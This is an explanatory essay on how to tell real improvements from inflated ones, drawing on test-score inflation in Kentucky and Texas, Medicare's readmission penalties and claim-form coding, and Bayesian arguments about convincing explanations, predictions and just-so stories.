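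Steel's own answer is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers work out the mechanism in the population they have studied, then compare it with the population they want to draw conclusions about, but only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. One of his examples is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly at all in mice. To decide which animal is the better guide to humans, researchers can compare a late stage, such as how much of the toxin binds to DNA in the liver, instead of every step between eating the toxin and developing a tumour. Any earlier difference that matters should show up there, unless the toxin can also cause cancer by a route that bypasses that stage.

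In Bangladesh, the equivalent would have been to check what the children ate. If children in the programme ate no more than before, the programme would fail, whatever the reason. But checking this would require enrolling families, and a pilot with a comparison group is already a small trial in the new place.

Another answer, from economists, is to adjust the original result for measured differences between the populations. In the Tamil Nadu example, they would find out how many Bangladeshi mothers control the food and reweight the average accordingly. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019) that such methods face the same circle, because they require so much knowledge of the new population that researchers could work out the effect from that knowledge alone. He also doubts that comparative process tracing will help much in typical policy applications.

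The circularity is most severe when a planner wants to know the exact size of an effect. Often a planner only needs to know whether the effect will be close to zero, which takes less information. Planners in Bangladesh could have learned that the programme was likely to fail by surveying who serves the meals, without measuring the programme's effect on children. A favourable survey would have been weaker evidence that the programme would work, since some other support factor might still have been missing.

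### Whether social scientists should require a mechanism

The Russo–Williamson thesis requires both a correlation and a mechanism. Yafeng Shan and Jon Williamson have extended it from medicine to the social sciences under the name Evidential Pluralism. Their view implies that reviewers of a policy should assess trials together with interviews, case studies and other research on the steps between the policy and its outcome. Many evidence reviews leave out this research on intermediate steps.

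Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that behavioural policies, which change how a choice is presented instead of changing the options, need evidence of their mechanism. Without enough of it, he says, people often can't tell whether a policy will work in a new setting, keep working, or leave people better off, and he would not call such a policy evidence-based. For example, if an employer enrols its staff in a pension automatically, more of them will save. They may stay enrolled because leaving takes effort, or because they read the default as advice. A trial at one firm could give the same result in both cases. But if effort is the reason, an easier form for leaving would weaken the policy, and if it's advice, the policy would fail at a firm whose staff distrust the management.

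Caterina Marchionni and Samuli Reijula agree that this information is valuable, but they deny that it is a different kind of evidence. In their account, evidence of a mechanism is information about the causal pathway from policy to outcome, and researchers can get it by testing whether each step affects the next. As in medicine, a trial can supply it, for example by varying how hard it is to leave the pension scheme. This seems right, and it means that a good story doesn't count as evidence simply because it isn't statistical.

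François Claveau tested the requirement on research into how labour-market institutions affect unemployment. He examined three causal claims and concluded that researchers had established one of them with evidence of a mechanism alone, the reverse of the smoking case. Claveau thinks researchers generally combine the two types of evidence because varied evidence is stronger than repeated evidence of one type. On this view, a mechanism adds more when errors in the evidence for it would be independent of errors in the result. For example, interviews by outsiders add more than an explanation that a policy's own managers wrote after seeing the score.

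Social scientists often use process tracing to look for a mechanism in a single case. They list what each explanation would lead them to find, and then search for it. In a *hoop test*, the explanation strongly predicts a finding, so failing to find it counts heavily against the explanation. For example, if mothers-in-law diverted the food, the children should have eaten little more than before. Suppose this finding has a probability of 95% if the explanation is true and 50% if it is false. Failing to find it is then ten times as probable if the explanation is false (50% against 5%), while finding it is less than twice as probable if the explanation is true.

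A *smoking-gun test* works the other way. Suppose an observer kept a diary of meals in which mothers-in-law repeatedly gave the programme's food to their grown sons. Such a diary is unlikely to exist even if the explanation is true, so its absence means little. But if it has a 20% chance of turning up when the explanation is true and a 1% chance when it is false, finding it strongly supports the explanation.

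Tracing a mechanism in one case shows that it links cause and effect there but does not show the net effect (Beach 2020), a limit that matters for scores. The diary would show that some food went astray, but not how much.

### Test scores in Kentucky and Texas

The link between a score and its target can also fail to hold under new conditions. A test may become a worse measure of children's reading once schools earn rewards for the results, as Goodhart's law predicts. American education researchers have checked for this by comparing gains on a test that carries rewards or penalties for schools with gains on an audit test, which covers similar material but carries neither.

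In 1991 Daniel Koretz, Robert Linn and colleagues reported an early example from a large school district that pressed its schools to raise test scores. When the district changed to a new test, its third-grade mathematics average fell by about half a school year. Within four years the average had returned to its earlier level. The researchers then gave the old test to a sample of classes, and those pupils scored about half a year lower than pupils had when that test counted. To check whether pupils had made less effort because the test didn't count, the researchers gave other classes a parallel version of the current test under the same conditions. Their scores were close to the official ones.

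Kentucky introduced a new state test in 1992, with cash rewards for schools that improved enough and sanctions for those that declined. In 1998 Koretz and Sheila Barron compared it with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils and gives no results for individual schools. The comparison was a fair one because Kentucky had partly modelled its test on the federal assessment. These were the gains in standard deviations:

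| Subject and grade | Years | Kentucky's test | NAEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, grade 4 | 1992–94 | about 0.75 | about 0 |
| Mathematics, grade 4 | 1992–96 | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| Mathematics, grade 8 | 1992–96 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

The mathematics gains were about four times as large on Kentucky's own test as on NAEP, the federal test, and the large reading gain did not appear on NAEP at all. If NAEP measured exactly what Kentucky wanted its pupils to know, roughly a quarter of the mathematics gain was real. Even that quarter may not have been due to the state's reforms, since NAEP mathematics scores rose by about as much nationwide.

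However, pupils may have learned things that Kentucky valued and NAEP left out, in which case the comparison understates the real gain. The comparison also could not show how the extra points arose, but a separate survey by Koretz and colleagues gives some evidence. Only a minority of Kentucky's teachers thought that broad improvements in knowledge had contributed a great deal to their schools' gains, and many more credited practice and familiarity with the test. Their answers are more credible because teachers had an interest in saying the opposite.

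A similar dispute arose in Texas in 2000. Stephen Klein and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, found that gains on the state's test in the 1990s were several times as large as the state's gains on NAEP. The gap between white pupils and Black and Hispanic pupils was also shrinking quickly on the state's test, while on NAEP it was large and, if anything, growing slightly. A ceiling effect could explain part of this difference, because when many white pupils already score near the top of an easy test, other groups can catch up without learning as much as the narrower gap suggests.

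Some of the improvement in Texas was real. Klein and colleagues found that fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP rose faster there than nationally. A few months earlier, another RAND team, under David Grissmer, had reported that Texas did very well on NAEP compared with other states after adjusting for pupils' family backgrounds. The two reports are compatible, although people treated them as contradictory, because a state can have an above-average real gain and still report one several times larger.

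### Which parts of a subject improved

In 2001 Koretz, Daniel McCaffrey and Laura Hamilton proposed a framework for judging such gains. They divided performance into elements, meaning all the skills and habits that affect a score, including ones that have nothing to do with the subject. Each element has a weight in the test and another weight in the conclusion that people want to draw from it. In simplified form,

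change in score = Σ (test weight × change in element)

change in target = Σ (target weight × change in element)

A gain is inflated if pupils improve mostly on elements that count for more in the test than in the target. Here is an invented example for a mathematics test:

| Element | Test weight | Target weight | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 0.6 | 0.4 | +10 |
| Geometry | 0.2 | 0.4 | −5 |
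| Probability | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Handling the question format | 0.2 | 0 | +20 |

The score rises by 9 points (6 from fractions and 4 from the format, less 1 from geometry). The target rises by only 2, because the improvement in fractions adds 4 and the decline in geometry subtracts 2.

The framework by Koretz and colleagues lists seven ways teachers respond to pressure on scores and connects each to whether the gain is real. Spending more time teaching, working harder and teaching more effectively all tend to produce real gains. Cheating produces only inflation. Moving time between topics, aligning lessons with official standards and coaching pupils for the test can produce real gains or inflation, depending on what the pupils gain and what they give up. A teacher's statement that lessons now match the state's standards is therefore weak evidence of a real gain unless we also know what the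 school stopped teaching.

The framework also explains why an audit test can mislead. NAEP has its own weights, which may differ from the target's as well as from the state test's. A gain that appears on both the state test and NAEP could come from an element that both overweight, as with a fresh test in the old formats. If the gains on the two tests differ, at least some of the gain doesn't generalise, but researchers have to look at separate topics and question formats to find out which part.

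### Hospital readmissions and a longer claim form

Researchers could follow one such gain through hospital records. In 2010 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began a programme to reduce readmissions, in which a patient returns to hospital within 30 days of leaving. From October 2012 it cut payments to hospitals with more readmissions than expected after heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia. The aim was better care, which a hospital might achieve by planning discharges carefully or checking on patients at home, so there was a plausible mechanism from the start.

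An early study cited in *The Medical Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (Ody and Cutler, 2019) found that readmissions for the three conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. The fall was largest for the hospitals and conditions subject to penalties, as one would expect if the penalties had caused it.

These percentages are adjusted for how ill the patients were. The adjusted rate is roughly

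average rate × (actual readmissions ÷ predicted readmissions)

and the prediction depends partly on the diagnoses that hospitals record. Suppose the average rate is 20%, and 20% of patients return, as predicted. If hospitals then record more diagnoses for the same patients and the prediction rises to 22%, the adjusted rate falls to 18.2%, although just as many patients come back.

Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues investigated the reported fall in hospital readmissions in 2018, using 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014. According to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, they attributed 63% of the fall to changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. The number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39% at the 3,259 hospitals in the programme and by 20% at 1,115 hospitals outside it. The larger rise suggests gaming by hospitals that stood to lose money, but the researchers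 said it was hard to know how much reflected manipulation and how much reflected sicker patients. Hospitals might also have recorded too few diagnoses before the programme and then become more accurate.

Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019), in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare's Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, found a more mundane explanation. Around January 2011, Medicare changed its electronic claims form, raising the maximum number of diagnoses from nine or ten to 25. The share of admissions listing nine or ten diagnoses fell from 81% in November 2010 to 15% in January 2011, when 70% listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer hardly changed. A campaign to make patients look sicker should also have added diagnoses to the shorter lists, and it would be unlikely to take effect everywhere within two months.

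Medicare's method of predicting a patient's risk also counts against the gaming explanation. It used claims from the previous twelve months and ignored many diagnoses that appeared only during the admission in question. To manipulate the prediction, hospitals would have had to exaggerate illnesses before that admission. The larger increase at hospitals in the programme could also have arisen without gaming, because their patients had more diagnoses to begin with and the old limit had cut off more of these.

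To measure the effect, Ody and colleagues recalculated the rates using only the first nine diagnoses on every claim. This reduced the estimated extra annual fall, beyond the earlier trend, between the programme's announcement and the first penalties from 1.04 percentage points to 0.54, or by 48%. The remaining extra fall totalled 1.35 points over the thirty months. They could not know exactly what hospitals would have recorded on the old form, but the first nine diagnoses were a reasonable substitute because hospitals listed the most informative ones first both before and after the change.

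In *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (2019), Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues used 48 million hospital discharges to look for a jump in recorded illness on the day the form changed. The number of illness categories recorded jumped by 17.7% for the conditions that carried penalties and by 17.9% for the others. Patients' age, which a new form could not affect, did not jump. The nearly equal increases fit a change of form much better than a response to penalties. However, after hospitals qualified for payments for using electronic records, recorded illness rose for the penalised conditions and fell slightly for the rest, which is the one pattern they found that fits gaming.

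In *Isolating Effects of Medicare Code Slot Expansion on Longitudinal Risk Assessment*, Khera, Altaf and colleagues (2019), who included developers of Medicare's readmission measures, disputed how much the form mattered. They added claims from outpatient visits and individual doctors, which Medicare also uses to predict risk, to the hospital claims. These often included diagnoses that didn't fit on the hospital's old form. With only hospital claims, the longer form raised the predicted risk of readmission, but with all the claims there was no significant jump. Ody and colleagues had not used the full set of doctors' claims, although their rates correlated highly (0.92) with those Medicare used for its first penalties. Khera and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell which method came closest to how ill patients were.

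Unadjusted rates avoid this dispute. MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, first reported that the unadjusted readmission rate for all conditions fell from 16.7% in 2010 to 15.0% in 2016. It then found that it had left out readmissions after the end of the 2016 fiscal year and corrected the second figure to 15.6%, which removed about a third of the reported fall.

The raw rate has the opposite weakness, because it isn't adjusted for patients becoming sicker. MedPAC found signs, independent of diagnosis codes, that admitted patients had become sicker. Between 2010 and 2017, admissions per person fell by 9.1% for heart failure and 21.9% for pneumonia, probably because doctors treated milder cases outside hospital. The share of heart failure patients who went home without needing home care fell from 49.1% to 45.1%. MedPAC concluded that some of the improvement was real and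 some came from coding, but the exact shares were difficult to determine.

### Whether the penalties caused what remained

Even if readmissions really fell, the penalties might not have caused the fall. The main evidence that they did was that readmissions fell more among penalised hospitals and conditions, but these had started with higher rates. If every rate drops by a tenth, a rate of 20% falls by 2 percentage points and a rate of 15% by 1.5. When Ody and colleagues compared proportional changes, the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. They concluded that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the system by about half as much as people had thought. They couldn't tell which, because hospitals and conditions without penalties might also have improved as a side effect of the programme.

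Penalised hospitals were also likely to improve by chance, because Medicare chose them for their bad past results and some had just been unlucky. Ody and Cutler describe a test by Joshi and colleagues, who set a placebo programme three years before the real one and used earlier data to choose which hospitals to "penalise". Those hospitals also improved, although they received no actual penalty. Joshi and colleagues estimated that this effect explained 74% to 86% of the penalised hospitals' greater improvement, leaving about 0.35 percentage points unexplained.

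Atul Gupta used a comparison that is less exposed to this problem. Poorer patients return to hospital more often, and Medicare's adjustment ignored poverty, so hospitals with many poor patients faced a higher risk of penalties for a lasting reason, not because of one bad year. Gupta estimated that the programme reduced readmissions by about 1 percentage point, and also found lower mortality. Ody and Cutler gave this study considerable weight and concluded in 2019 that the programme probably had a small, favourable effect.

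Later work on observation stays, in which a hospital keeps a patient without formally admitting them, makes that conclusion less secure. These stays often look the same as short admissions, but Medicare doesn't count them as readmissions, nor does it count returns that follow them. *Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) analysed 8.9 million hospital stays and included observation stays both as initial stays and as readmissions. The fall in readmissions for the targeted conditions shrank from 1.48 percentage points to 0.66. The analysis had already limited each claim to nine diagnoses, so this change was separate from the effect of the longer claim form. On the official definition, readmissions had fallen by 0.35 points more for the targeted conditions than for the others. With observation stays included, they fell by 0.10 points less,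 a difference that could easily be chance.

Sceptics' explanations need testing as well. Here the sceptics were right that much of the gain was not real, but the obvious explanation, that hospitals hid readmissions by relabelling them as observation stays, was apparently wrong. Other Medicare rules were already pushing hospitals towards observation stays, for example by refusing payment for some short admissions. According to *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective*, Wright and colleagues found that observation stays rose from 2.2% to 4.0% of hospital stays for the targeted conditions and from 4.2% to 5.8% for the others. Because the growth was similar, they concluded that hospitals had not deliberately substituted observation stays for readmissions to avoid penalties.

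The official measure also misses patients who return to the emergency department and go home again. Pyakuryal, Pudasainee and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department and Observation Revisits and the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, counted all 11,633 returns within 30 days among patients of one Milwaukee hospital network from 2015 to 2023, and 27% were emergency visits or observation stays. That figure covers a single network and doesn't show a trend, but OR Manager, a trade publication, describes a national study in which such returns increased by more than readmissions fell. The national study found no change in mortality, whereas Gupta had found a decline.

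Medicare still uses the score. *Medicare penalizes more hospitals for readmissions* (Parduhn, October 2026) reported that about 80% of hospitals were losing some payment because of it, up from 78% a year earlier. The calculation still leaves out patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, who tend to be healthier. Research from 2026, described in the University of Michigan's *Missing Medicare data alters hospital penalties, U-M study finds*, suggests that this omission misdirects nearly $300 million in penalties. Two hospitals that take the same steps to prevent readmissions can receive different scores because their patients have different insurance.

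## How much an explanation should change the probability that a gain is real

Telling a real gain from an unreal one takes some knowledge of causes. Miller and colleagues proved a version of this for organisations that design decision rules. Suppose the employer in their hiring example doesn't know whether open-source contributions cause engineering skill or the reverse. It asks a procedure for a hiring rule that will make applicants more skilled, in a setting where applicants can change only their contributions. If contributions cause skill, such a rule exists and the procedure must find it. If skill causes contributions, no rule can work and the procedure must report failure. Either way, the employer learns the direction of causation from the answer, which it could not generally learn by observing applicants. So any procedure that reliably gives people incentives to improve must already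 have solved a problem of causal inference. (The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect.)

The theorem is about designing incentives in advance, not judging one gain afterwards, and Miller and colleagues say it doesn't make the problem hopeless. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) even treats gaming as a source of information. The decision-maker doesn't know at first which features affect the outcome, and learns this from what happens when people change them. That works only if someone eventually observes the outcome.

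When nobody can observe the target, people have to rely on an explanation, and they can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much it should change the probability that the gain is real.

### The arithmetic of a convincing explanation

Let R be the statement that a gain is real, and E the event that someone offers a convincing explanation of it. Bayes' theorem gives

P(R | E) = P(E | R) × P(R) / P(E)

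P(not R | E) = P(E | not R) × P(not R) / P(E)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(E):

P(R | E) / P(not R | E) = [P(R) / P(not R)] × [P(E | R) / P(E | not R)]

The odds that the gain is real after hearing the explanation equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The prior odds should already account for the gain itself and anything else the listener knows. Because a gain can be partly real, R, the claim that the gain is real, has to be a definite statement, such as "at least half of the points came through reading".

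If 100 of 200 reported gains are real, and 90% of the real gains and 30% of the unreal ones come with a convincing explanation, then 90 + 30 = 120 gains have one, and 90 of those are real. A convincing explanation therefore raises the probability that a gain is real from 50% to 75%. With the same rates, it would raise a starting probability of 10% to 25%.

Now suppose people are better at explaining gains, and produce a convincing account for 85% of the unreal ones. Of the 175 explained gains, 90 are real, or about 51%. The explanations may be just as good as before, but hearing one barely changes the probability that the gain is real.

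A missing explanation also becomes weaker evidence against a gain as explanations get easier to produce. In the first case, 10 real gains and 70 unreal ones lack a convincing explanation, so an unexplained gain has only a 12.5% chance of being real. In the second case, 10 real gains and 15 unreal ones lack one, so the chance is 40%. A listener who was right to distrust unexplained gains in the first case should distrust them less in the second.

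A convincing explanation is weaker evidence if the explainer drafted several and showed only the best. Suppose each account of an unreal gain has a 30% chance of convincing people, and the explainer drafts five independent accounts. The chance that at least one convinces is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Someone who explains a real gain in the same way will almost always succeed, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. That raises the probability that the gain is real from 50% to only about 55%. Five drafts of one idea would help the explainer less, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

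A convincing explanation can even count against a gain. Real effects can go unexplained for years, as aspirin's did, so fewer than 90% of real gains may come with a convincing explanation. If only 60% do, while skilled explainers produce one for 85% of unreal gains, a gain with a convincing explanation has a 41% chance of being real.

All these percentages are invented. The rate for unreal gains matters most, and one can estimate it by running the whole procedure where no real effect can exist (a negative control).

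### Phantom evidence

In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) apply this arithmetic to scientific results produced with generative AI. They compare the probability that a result looks convincing when it has achieved its target with the probability that it looks convincing when it hasn't. The first is often close to 1, so in their view the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on the second.

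They argue that people underestimate the second probability because they compare a convincing result with everything that could conceivably have appeared. In their example, an observer imagines a million possible outputs and treats a convincing one as a one-in-a-million event. But the system produces only a narrow range of outputs, and 1 in 50 looks convincing even without the target. If genuine successes look convincing 90% of the time, the observer thinks the likelihood ratio is 900,000 when it is actually 45. They call this gap, measured on a logarithmic scale, "phantom evidence".

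Selection reduces the ratio further. If g is the chance that one attempt looks convincing without the target, and m is the effective number of independent attempts, then

P(convincing | target absent) ≈ 1 − (1 − g)^m

The five drafts above are the case where g is 0.3 and m is 5. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's illustration, each attempt has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a convincing result when the target is absent. With 20 attempts, the chance of at least one such result rises from 2% to 33%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 45 to 2.7. After about 35 attempts, that chance exceeds 50%.

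Their formula also covers leakage, where information from the evaluation gets into the work it is meant to evaluate. It replaces g with

(1 − λ) × g + λ × r

where λ is the degree of leakage and r is the chance that a leaked attempt looks convincing without the target. Suppose the school's assessors will check its explanation against reading speed and homework time, and the author has already seen both. If λ is 0.5 and r is 0.95, a single attempt succeeds 62.5% of the time instead of 30%.

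A large collection of convincing examples also provides less evidence than its size suggests, because examples from one source tend to share the same faults. In a simple model by Kamitani and Shirakawa, n examples whose errors have a correlation of ρ provide as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 examples provide as much evidence as about nine independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above ten.

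They work through a case from their own field, the reconstruction of images from brain activity. An image generator can produce a realistic picture from almost any input, so a realistic picture might appear 95% of the time when it carries information from the brain and 90% of the time when it doesn't. Seeing one would then multiply the odds that the reconstruction is genuine by only 1.06. If the test is instead to use the picture to identify what the person saw from 100 candidates, a genuine reconstruction might succeed 90% of the time and a spurious one 1%, so a success would multiply the odds by 90. These figures are hypothetical, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how the picture is tested. An explanation that "sounds right" is weak evidence for the same reason as a realistic picture, because people can often produce one whether or not the gain is real.

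The phantom evidence is hard to measure because it depends on how many possibilities the observer had in mind, and people may disagree about which analyses count as separate attempts. Kamitani and Shirakawa acknowledge both problems and say their breakdown shows where the error comes from, not how large it is. The likelihood ratio is the better number to ask for because it doesn't depend on what the observer imagined.

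### Whether polishing can add information

Kamitani and Shirakawa also argue that no amount of work on a result's presentation can add evidence. They picture a chain:

target → primary data → exhibit → judgement

The exhibit is whatever the audience sees, such as an image, a chart or an explanation. If each stage of the chain depends only on the one before it, information about the target can't increase along the chain, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality. For the school, the chain runs from reading ability to test scores to a report to a reader's opinion. If an 8-point rise is equally likely with and without better reading, a report based only on the rise can't distinguish the two, however well written. Another language model that grades the report from its wording alone can't distinguish them either.

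The theorem is correct, but it assumes that the explanation is derived only from the scores, which is often false. A teacher who explains the gain may have spent a year listening to the pupils read, and so have observations that didn't come from the test scores. The inequality still holds if those observations are counted as extra primary data, but the explanation then carries more information than the scores did. An author who has seen only the scores has no such observations to report. It is therefore reasonable to give more weight to an explanation from someone who could observe more than the scores, if there is also reason to trust them.

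The theorem also describes a limit that real readers rarely reach. The school's results might already show that scores rose only in classes that read aloud, but a reader might not notice this until they read the report. Kamitani and Shirakawa allow for this, since later work can preserve information that would otherwise be lost.

The most important exception is that an explanation, unlike a picture, has implications people can check. The school's account implies that pupils now read faster, that the fastest improvers gained most, and that the gain should survive a change of question format. Suppose the explanation alone has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.85, or 1.06, and an outsider then tests one of its implications. If the test succeeds for 80% of real gains and 10% of unreal ones, a success brings the combined ratio to about 8.5, and a 50% probability that the gain is real rises to 89%.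 Nearly all of that increase comes from the test, but people might not have known what to test without the explanation.

Kamitani and Shirakawa would agree with this. They say their warning weakens where independent checks are easy to run, and they recommend asking for inspectable proofs, procedures that others can reproduce, predictions registered in advance, and checks that are easiest to pass by actually achieving the target. Where such checks are routine, even an untested claim carries some weight, because someone whose gain wasn't real would risk being found out, a risk that doesn't exist if nobody ever checks.

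### Predictions and explanations made afterwards

A school that waits for its results can fit the explanation to them. If scores rose most on multiple-choice questions, it can say the programme taught pupils to weigh alternatives. If they rose most on written answers, it can say the programme taught pupils to express what they understood. Suppose the school had instead predicted, before the programme began, that the largest gains would be on written answers about long passages. If better reading would produce that pattern 60% of the time and format practice 10%, seeing it multiplies the odds of better reading over format practice by six.

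The philosopher Patrick Maher gave a purer example, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts heads for the next flip. Another person predicts all 100 flips in advance, also with heads last, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust only the second person about the last flip. Getting 99 flips right by luck is so unlikely that this person almost certainly has a reliable method, whereas anyone can recite results they have seen.

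But it is odd that the date of a claim should matter. Two schools might propose the same mechanism for the same results, one before seeing them and one after. Whether the mechanism is correct doesn't depend on the timing, and neither does how well it fits the results. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary". He argued that it seems real because people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some other reason to believe it, so a mere guess gets no extra support from being made early.

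Philosophers have mostly accepted part of this objection. They now tend to ask whether someone used the data to build the hypothesis, rather than when the data arrived. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, gives the usual example, an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers knew about long before Einstein's general theory of relativity. Einstein seemingly didn't use it to construct the theory, so the theory gets credit for predicting it. On the most widely held views, prediction is valuable only as a sign of something else that is valuable in itself.

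In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) argue that accurate prediction can be evidence against overfitting. Data contain random errors, and a theory with enough adjustable parts can fit the errors along with the pattern, which makes it worse at predicting new data. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny builds her theory from the first part and accurately predicts the rest, while Annie builds hers from all of it. If we know nothing else about the theories or how the scientists built them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

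If we can inspect both theories, we can look for overfitting directly. One method scores a model as

log P(data | best-fitting version) − k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. A model with a log-likelihood of −50 and 3 parameters scores −53. One that fits better, at −47, but needs 10 parameters scores −57, so we should expect it to predict less well. Once we have these scores, it no longer matters who predicted what. In the same way, an assessor who could see every draft, every analysis and all the data behind an explanation would have little reason to care when its author wrote it. Assessors of score gains can rarely see all that, which is why advance predictions are useful to them.

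### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo attributes the value of predictions to the severity of the tests they provide. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it would probably have failed had it been false. A hypothesis built from data can still pass a severe test on the same data. For example, when a teacher calculates a class's average SAT score, the result comes entirely from the pupils' scores, but it could hardly fit them if it were false.

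Mayo contrasts this with a study that compared many features of infant care, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It looked at so many pairs that some strong correlations would probably appear by chance, even if no real connection existed. A researcher who picked one afterwards as a hypothesis would therefore not have tested it severely. Hitchcock and Sober object that Mayo uses different definitions of severity in the two cases. Mayo accepts that there are two versions but says they express a single idea.

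Post hoc explanations of a score gain are usually more like the infant study than the class average. The author searches many possible stories for one that fits, and would probably have found one even if the gain weren't real. Assessing a test's severity means accounting for this search as well as the likelihood ratio. Kamitani and Shirakawa likewise say that a high ratio for the winning result doesn't establish severity unless its author also reports how many attempts there were.

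A successful prediction is also weak evidence if it would probably have come true whether or not the gain was real. If the school predicts another 8-point gain on a new paper in the old formats, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, even if the school makes the prediction publicly and a year in advance. For stronger evidence, the school would need to predict something that format practice is unlikely to produce, such as better answers in a spoken interview about an unfamiliar book.

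Dellsén points out a drawback of predictions that is easy to overlook. Someone who has committed to a prediction has a reason to make the data agree with it, perhaps without realising. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, and more than 40 French scientists reported seeing its effects, but it didn't exist. To show how this matters, Dellsén uses a rule for updating on uncertain data:

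new P(H) = P(H | D) × new P(D) + P(H | not D) × new P(not D)

Suppose a hypothesis has a probability of 80% if the data are accurate and 30% if they aren't. Someone who is 95% sure the data are accurate should give the hypothesis a probability of 77.5%, and someone who is only 80% sure should give it 70%.

Dellsén argues that scientists who form their hypothesis after the data are collected have less motive to distort the data, because they had no stake in the result. That is plausible for much of science, but it hardly applies to a score that people are trying to raise. The school wants a high score whichever explanation it gives, so waiting to explain the gain doesn't make the score more trustworthy. The argument does apply to the intermediate steps. If the school has predicted faster reading, it has a motive to find it, so someone else should measure reading speed.

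### The best of a bad lot

People who ask for a mechanism often reason by inference to the best explanation. They pick the available explanation that would best account for the facts and conclude that it is probably true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that this explanation may only be the best of a bad lot, because the true one may not be among those compared.

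Suppose the school considers three explanations for the gain: reading aloud made pupils more fluent, the new books taught them more vocabulary, or the stories made them want to read. Given its evidence, the school would put the probability of the fluency explanation at 70% if one of the three had to be right. But if there is only a 40% chance that the list contains the right explanation, that probability drops to 28% (0.7 × 0.4). All three explanations assume that the pupils read better, so comparing them can't reveal that the gain came from practice with the test format.

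Peter Lipton, a defender of this kind of inference, replied that people can't rank explanations reliably unless their background beliefs are largely true. Those beliefs came from earlier inferences of the same kind, so some of the earlier lists of explanations must have contained the true one. This reply is fairly good for a mature science whose members compete to think of alternatives, but much weaker when one party draws up the list and would prefer some explanations to be right.

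Assessors can improve their list of possible explanations by always including the known ways a score can rise without its target improving: chance, selection among many attempts, leaked answers, practice with the format and changes in how people record the data. The list may still be incomplete. Anyone who considered only better care and deliberate manipulation as explanations of Medicare's readmission rates would have missed the longer claims form.

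Having a poor reason to believe an explanation doesn't make the explanation less likely to be true. Dellsén notes that a hypothesis can be correct even if its author designed it to fit the data. If the school would have offered the fluency account whatever had happened, hearing it should not change a listener's opinion.

### Just-so stories

Evolutionary biologists have long argued about explanations that are too easy to produce. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused many colleagues of explaining almost every trait as an adaptation. They said these biologists tried another adaptive story whenever one failed, and accepted a story once it was consistent with natural selection. Critics call such accounts just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's children's tales about how animals got their features.

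One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study of mountain bluebirds by David Barash. Barash placed a stuffed male near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards, at ten-day intervals. The resident males were aggressive the first time and much less so later. Barash argued that a male has most to lose from a rival before the eggs are laid, when the rival could still father the chicks. Gould and Lewontin suggested that the males might have learned that the bird was stuffed. Barash could have tested this by showing the stuffed bird for the first time to males whose mates had already laid.

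Adaptationists replied that their method is a way of finding hypotheses, which they can then test. Ernst Mayr argued in 1983 that asking what an organ is for had driven progress in physiology for centuries, and that trying a second hypothesis after the first fails is ordinary scientific practice. Some adaptive stories have also passed demanding tests. If sperm from different males compete when a female mates with several partners, males should have larger testes for their body size in species where females do this. Alexander Harcourt and colleagues compared primate species in 1981 and found this pattern. Chimpanzees, whose females mate with many males, have far larger testes than gorillas, although gorillas are much heavier.

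The reply is a good defence of proposing such stories, but not of believing them before they are tested. The primate comparison is evidence because the pattern could easily have been absent, whereas Barash's data would have looked much the same if the birds had just got used to the model. Trying another explanation for a score gain after the first one fails is harmless if researchers report the failures and test the replacement on new data. If they do neither, they are again presenting only the best of several attempts.

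### Why extra detail makes an account less probable

Adding details to an explanation can make it more vivid but not more probable, because each added claim must also be true. "The programme improved reading" is at least as probable as "the programme improved reading by making pupils more fluent". An explanation with four steps, each 90% likely if the earlier ones are true, has a 66% chance of being entirely right. With seven such steps, the chance is 48%.

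Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, tested a large language model's own story in this way. They asked the model to explain how an imaginary person in the United States became homeless. In the model's story, a man with schizophrenia and patchy access to medication lost three jobs, was evicted when his savings ran out, had no family to help him and ended up on the streets. In separate conversations, they asked the same model how likely each event was to lead to the next. It gave 0.55, 0.8, 0.05 and 0.2. The product gives the whole sequence a probability of about 0.0044, given the illness at the start.

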